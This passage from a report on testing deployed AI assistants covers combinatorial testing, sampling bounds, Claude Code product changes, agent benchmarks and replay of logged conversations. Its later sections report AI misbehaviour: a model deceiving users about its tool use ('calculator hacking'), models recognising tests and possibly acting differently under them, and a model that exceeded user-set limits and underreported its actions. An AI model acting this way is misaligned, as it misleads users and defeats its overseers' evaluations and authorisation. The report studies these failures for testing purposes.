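This supports the premise that models fail more often on new combinations, although "new" here means absent from training, which outsiders usually can't determine for a deployed model. At 45 degrees, the network also failed on half of the images that contained no new pair, so the four factors evidently left out much of what made a rotated digit difficult.

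In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights on 1,500 questions about images. They altered the image, the question, or both. There were five kinds of change to the image, such as blurring, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This made 40 single changes and 400 joint ones for every question, so they could run the complete set and check what a smaller set would have missed.

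On average, two changes together lowered accuracy by about as much as their separate effects would predict. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 71.5 per cent on the original questions, 69.4 per cent with one change and 67.3 per cent with two. If each change separately preserves about 97 per cent of the correct answers, accuracy with both should be about 67.4 per cent. The same rough calculation is within 0.2 percentage points of the measured result for all four models.

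Results for individual questions look different from the averages. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but it failed at least one of the 400 joint changes on 29 per cent of them. For Qwen3-VL the figure was 26 per cent. Nearly all the failures were real, since about 90 per cent recurred when the researchers ran the same inputs again. Yet fewer than 0.6 per cent of the joint tests on these questions failed, so someone who asked one of them under a randomly chosen pair of changes would get a wrong answer about once in 200 times. The 29 per cent is the share of questions with at least one weak spot, which would matter more to a company that asks the same questions every day under changing conditions.

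Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 joint tests for each question. That is the smallest number that covers all pairs when the type and the strength of each change count as separate factors:

| How the tester chooses the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| By a covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
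| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| By where other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice by 10 to 13 points, but starting with the strongest changes worked better. A covering array tests blurring together with typing errors at only one or a few of the 16 combinations of strength, so it can miss the particular combinations where failures occurred. Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 joint tests at maximum strength, the two Qwen models still failed on 11 to 14 per cent elsewhere in the set.

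The most effective test order used records of earlier failures. A company could start keeping these records with its first assistant and use them again when it changes models. But M3-Test covered disturbances such as blurred images and typing errors, not combinations of a task's basic parts, so it can't show how well the same approach would find failures to combine skills.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts a classifier's results on larger combinations of changes instead of running those tests. Multiplying the classifier's accuracies under each separate change would be enough if the changes acted independently, but they often interact, so *TestifAI* uses a statistical model trained on the results of tests with one and two changes. On five image and language classification tasks, the model predicted robustness to three and four changes with an overall error below 7 per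 cent and saved 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. This suggests that failures on untested combinations are often predictable on average. The error could still be large for particular combinations, which are what a search for competence gaps is meant to find.

### Choosing the factors

All of these methods need a list of factors, but people can ask a general assistant about anything, and nobody agrees on which features of a request matter. A tester with a bad list could reach 100 per cent coverage and learn nothing about the model's weaknesses. In Cody and colleagues' first experiments, the link between coverage and error disappeared when they left out the map of similar images, because the other two factors barely change when a digit is rotated.

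One response is to start from what the system is supposed to do. CheckList, a method for testing language software, organises tests by capability and by type of test. For the booking assistant, the capabilities might be converting times, reading prices and applying limits. For each one, the company could write some requests with known answers, and some variations on requests that should not change the answer. A checklist makes sure that nobody forgets a capability, but testing each one separately would not expose a failure to combine them. Using the capabilities as factors in a covering array would at least test every pair together in some request.

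The objection is much weaker for an assistant with a narrow job. Ana's company can list most features of a booking from its logs and spending policy, and add a factor whenever a failure reveals one it had missed. It should also remove impossible combinations. In an example from Qin and colleagues, two of the 36 possible configurations break a rule of the system, and nine tests cover every valid pair. For a chatbot that anyone can ask anything, a covering array can only show that the model handles the factors the tester thought of.

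### No failures in 300 cases

The company also can't use a covering array to estimate how often its assistant will fail, because the nine requests in the table are not a random sample of what people ask. To estimate that rate, it has to draw requests at random from the logs. Suppose it tests 300 and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent and smaller when p is higher. The company can then be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

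In a real example from M3-Test, two people checked 300 of its altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning. Wan and Wang report that at least 98.7 per cent of such questions should keep theirs, so up to 1.3 per cent might not. That limit is slightly higher than 1 per cent because they used a different formula, the Wilson interval. They sampled equally from every type of change, strength and source, so the result applies to that even mix.

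The bound of 1 per cent applies only to requests like those in the sample. If 5 per cent of the logged requests were rare combinations, the 300 cases would contain about 15 of them, and no failures in 15 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. A combination that occurs once in every 1,000 requests would be missing from about three in four such samples. If Ana's colleagues start to book more rooms with hourly prices next year, the old result will no longer describe their requests. A company that is worried about one combination should draw all 300 cases from requests that contain it.

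## Testing the whole deployed system

A result from 300 logged requests describes the assistant as it was when it answered them. The assistant's maker can change the instructions, tools, stored facts and filters around the model overnight without changing its weights. Ana's company therefore has to test the product as its staff will use it.

### The parts around the model

Each part of a product can make up for something the model can't do, or stop the model from doing something it can. Here are some invented examples for Ana's assistant:

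| Part of the product | How it could supply a skill | How it could hide a skill |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions, which the maker places before every request | A note that Toronto and Lisbon change their clocks on different dates | A length limit that stops the model from writing out its steps |
| Tools | A calendar function that converts times | A price list that returns only the morning price |
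| Memory | A saved booking that the model can copy | A harness that deletes the model's earlier reasoning |
| Routing, which sends each request to one of several models | A request that looks hard goes to the strongest model | A short request goes to the weakest model, although it needs three steps |
| Safety filters, which block some requests and answers | A filter that rejects any room above 200 euros | A filter that mistakes a client's name for private data |
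| Updates without notice | A new version fixes the clock error | A later version brings it back |

A skill that comes from a tool is as useful to the company as one in the weights, provided the tool works. But if the calendar function does every conversion, ordinary tests won't show what the assistant does when the function is down. The company should run some requests with the function switched off and check whether the assistant converts the time correctly, admits that it can't, or makes up an answer.

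The six parts, with three variants each, make 729 possible versions of the product, and a request that works in one may fail in another. A covering array would cut the number of tests, but the company can include only the parts it knows about, and a supplier may not disclose how it routes requests or what its filters block.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, got worse for some users in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product. For someone using the Opus 4.6 model with default settings, they produced this sequence:

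| Dates in 2026 | State of the product |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort, and a fault that deleted earlier reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | High effort again, but the fault remained |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three problems |
| 16 to 19 April | A new instruction that limited the length of answers |
| From 20 April | None of the three problems |

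Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so the model can see why it made earlier changes. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected only sessions with a long break, so a test that started a new session for each task would have missed it. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated changes also made it hard for staff to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

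The length instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7.

None of this affected Anthropic's API, through which developers send requests directly to its models. A company relying on benchmark scores from the API would have seen no decline, even while its programmers were struggling.

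Users noticed the change before Anthropic's tests detected it. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by one of them, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes match those she found. Her audit shows that a customer with good records can detect a change that its supplier has missed.

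### Results that expire or must stay exact

Agents, models that use tools over many steps, often have to pass the result of one step to the next under strict conditions. Suppose the booking system holds a room for ten minutes and gives Ana's assistant a long code to confirm the booking. The confirmation fails if the assistant is late or gets one character wrong, even if it interpreted her request correctly.

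*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 tasks of this kind. In one, an agent has to download three files whose links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. If the agent leaves the 10-second link until last, it gets to it after 16 seconds, by which time the link has expired. The tasks run on a simulated clock, and a program checks the results, so no language model is needed to judge them.

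The researchers ran 38 models three times on each task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs, or 77.8 per cent. Of its 22 failures, 21 came from seven tasks that it failed every time. This looks like a set of competence gaps rather than random slips, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers set the models to choose the most probable word at each step, so the three runs were close to repeats. Every other model with published results for each task also failed the same four of these seven tasks. One of the four requires the agent to preserve a web address of 8,192 bytes over a long conversation. Each task comes with a program that can solve it, but nobody has tested people on the tasks.

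Some failures can come from the software around the model. In one example, the agent has to pass a signed address with 256 characters of parameters through a tool that accepts only 200. An agent that copies the address will always fail, but the harness can remove this difficulty by storing the address and giving the agent a short name to use instead. The team did not test each step of the tasks separately, so the scores don't measure how often models failed to combine steps they could do.

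### A fall between two versions

The same benchmark shows how much a change of version can matter. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have the same pretraining and differ in their later training. Sorting the 33 tasks by type gives these numbers of successful runs:

| What the task requires | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to time limits (4 tasks) | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Copying exactly (5 tasks) | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
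| Both (24 tasks) | 51 of 72 | 37 of 72 | 55 of 72 |
| All tasks | 70.7% | 48.5% | 74.7% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the fall in exact copying, which was the steepest in percentage points. But there are only five copying tasks, and two of them account for the whole fall. GPT-5.1 got worse on all three types of task, and 14 of the 22 lost runs came from tasks that required both abilities. The types of error do support the researchers' reading, because wrong values caused 21 of GPT-5.1's 51 failures and had nearly disappeared in GPT-5. The researchers suggest that later training weakened habits such as waiting and copying exactly, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

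GPT-5.1 also improved on some tasks. GPT-5 had never solved a task that involves undoing a chain of operations across several services, but GPT-5.1 solved it in all three runs. A company that switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have seen better or worse results, depending on which of these tasks resembled its own work.

### Good single steps and long tasks

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on the failures of agents, and concluded that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, for example, leading models are good at choosing a function for a single request, but do much worse when they must keep track of information over several turns or decide whether to use a tool at all. In TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under many constraints,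 GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in only 0.6 per cent of its plans, although it met individual constraints far more often.

As with the steps of a booking, ordinary errors could produce much of this pattern. Two agents that get 95 and 98 per cent of their tool calls right differ little on a single call, but if their errors are independent, they will complete 20 calls in a row about 36 and 67 per cent of the time.

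Albayaydh and colleagues argue that failure grows faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict, but some of their evidence fits a constant rate quite well. They cite measurements by METR, a research organisation, in which models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10 per cent of the time at tasks that take people over four hours. At a constant error rate, an agent that completed 10 per cent of four-hour tasks would complete about 96 per cent of four-minute ones. METR's figures are also out of date, since it reported in May 2026 that one model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time.

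Better evidence comes from a study of web agents that the review describes. The agents succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the same task was part of a longer history, even though the necessary information was still in the model's input. They often lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. Ana's assistant should therefore be tested on a booking request both in a fresh conversation and late in a long one.

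The review also gives examples in which the system around the model improves results. Stronger reasoning models raised the TravelPlanner score to about 10 per cent, and adding outside programs that check the plans raised it to about 65 per cent. On another leaderboard, however, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs studied, whereas Claude Code's users complained when Anthropic reduced the effort setting. A company therefore has to find out which setting suits its own tasks.

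### Replaying real conversations

Ana's company can sample requests from its logs and check the assistant's answers, but this only covers a version that people are already using. The company can test a new version before it replaces the old one by replaying the logged requests.

OpenAI has tried this in a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

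In 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with seven times for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were, on average, only about as accurate as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because many of the rates had hardly moved.

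The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The model was the same in both settings, so this is direct evidence that the rest of the system affects a model's behavior.

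Tools make replay harder, because an unreleased agent might damage live systems. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. At first, it wrongly chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The judge was also a language model, so it may have missed differences that would matter to a person.

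Models are also less likely to recognise realistic requests as tests. When researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of those from either real or replayed conversations. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it, and its results would then be a poor guide to ordinary use.

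This research measured misbehaviour, not competence, though OpenAI says the technique could simulate any property of a deployed model. A competence test would need a correct answer for every request, which is difficult for open-ended conversations but easy for bookings, because a program can check the time and price.

### Who is missing from the logs

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. These rules probably left out Ana's company and many of the requests most similar to its own.

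Outside evaluators generally can't see such conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When predicting which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Old public data is therefore somewhat useful, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

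Ana's company has its own logs, but they contain her colleagues' calendars and her clients' names. Removing those details protects people but can spoil the test. If the redaction software replaces "Kathmandu" with "a city", the request no longer requires an unusual time conversion.

Logs also contain only what people asked the old assistant to do. If it often got hourly prices wrong, Ana's colleagues may have stopped asking it to book those rooms, and the sample would make the problem look rare. Like any random sample, it will also miss very rare failures.

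The company can fill some of these gaps by recombining elements of real requests. Suppose the log shows the assistant booking a room with permission to spend money. The tester could keep the goal but change the permission, so that the assistant may only propose a room, or keep both and make the price list unavailable. Another version could ask it to move an existing booking under the new permission. The combination may be new even though each element comes from real use. The tester has to work out the correct response for each combination, and the results don't show how often a failure would occur in practice.

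### Relying on favourable generalisation

A product meets so many combinations that its training may not prepare it for all of them. A common criticism of AI companies is that much of their later training uses tasks chosen largely because they are easy to grade, and that the companies then hope their models behave well on everything else. The Mellum 2 team's preference for automatically checkable prompts gives this criticism some support. Requests that are private, unusual or hard to grade are likely to be scarce in such training, and every user request is made after the training data was collected.

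Research on agents that operate phone and computer screens offers some support. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on five benchmarks. Later models had made large gains on two benchmarks that probably resembled their training data, but scores dropped markedly on longer tasks and on other platforms. The drop on other platforms is the better evidence, because longer tasks are harder for any agent. The researchers also hid the button an agent had to press. An agent that still tapped the right place was probably relying on where such buttons usually are. The researchers conclude that memorisation often outweighs reasoning in these models.

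There are good reasons to expect generalisation to work often, but they don't show a company which combinations its model will fail on. The selected tasks are only the last part of a model's training history. Pretraining covers far more subjects, and later training may mainly teach a model to use what it already has. GPT-6 Astra's results on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 also show that recent models can learn unfamiliar rules. Developers are already widening their training, and some learn from users. However, GPT-5.1's results show that an update can make a model worse at something its predecessor did well.

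The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* is mainly about a related problem, whether AI systems will keep making acceptable decisions in situations they never trained on. It gives the analogy of a network that learns to recognise forks by training on ones with three and five tines. A four-tined fork lies between these familiar cases. A six-tined fork lies outside them in one respect, and a wooden fork with two tines, lit strangely and viewed from below, lies outside them in several. The essay recommends adding to the training set both new types of decision, such as whether to help a user evade the developer's controls, and new contexts for each type. Even a small share of such examples might help, using only modest resources.

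The essay acknowledges that little research tests the idea directly on alignment, and that training a system to state certain goals could create false confidence if the rest of its training works against those goals. The evidence is stronger for competence, since Hill and colleagues' simulated robot did much better after more varied practice. But the robot still failed often, and a developer can't train on every combination. Broader training also leaves fewer combinations for testing, since a combination in the training set no longer shows how the model handles something new.

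### Ability and permission

An assistant can have the skill to complete a request and still fail by ignoring its instructions. For example, it might work out the Toronto time and the room price correctly, then book a 240-euro room despite a 200-euro limit. If it had misread the time and booked that room, it would have made an error of competence instead.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the second problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits that users had set. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes a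 statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on telling users what it had done.

A tester can measure competence with tasks that the assistant can complete within the rules. Testing whether it respects the rules requires tasks that it can't complete without breaking them, such as booking a room on a day when every free room costs 240 euros. The right response there is to stop and ask Ana. A single score can hide which problem caused a failure. In one ContractBench task, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5 passed in all three runs and GPT-5.1 in none, but the pass rates alone don't show whether GPT-5.1 took the shortcut or failed in some other way.

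### What a decision to deploy can rest on

Before relying on the assistant, Ana's company should record the model version, system instructions, reasoning effort, tools and date of its tests. If the supplier offers a fixed version of the model, the company should use it, although the Claude Code episode shows that the product can still change when the model doesn't. The company can then decide which tasks to hand over based on which combinations passed. If the assistant handles flat prices reliably but not hourly ones, a person can check the hourly bookings. The booking system can also refuse any room above 200 euros, so that the limit doesn't depend on the assistant.

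After each update, the company should rerun the same requests, including every request that has caused trouble before. The smaller the fall in success rate it wants to detect, the more requests it needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 87 per cent, it needs about 1,800 separate requests per version. Reusing the same requests reduces this number, but a small general test will still miss such a change, as Anthropic's did. Detecting a fall from 90 to 40 per cent on one combination takes only about 15 requests per version. A short list of important combinations therefore takes few requests to retest, while small general declines are easier to find in records of daily use.

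Those records can be simple. Suppose Ana's colleagues normally correct 10 of the assistant's 500 bookings each week. By chance, 20 or more corrections would occur in fewer than one week in 200, so such a week would be worth investigating even if the supplier had announced no change. Monitoring finds only the mistakes that people notice, and some people will not notice a mistake until they arrive at a room that someone else has booked.

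Suppliers could make deployed systems easier to test. Anthropic now says it will run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system instructions, test the effect of individual lines, and release risky changes gradually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that there is little transparency about how often deployed models change. For systems that keep learning during use, it suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, re-evaluating it if it drifts further, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. Nobody has fully developed these measures. They would matter most for products such as Cursor's, where a new version of the model can appear every five hours, before a person could check even a few hundred answers by hand.
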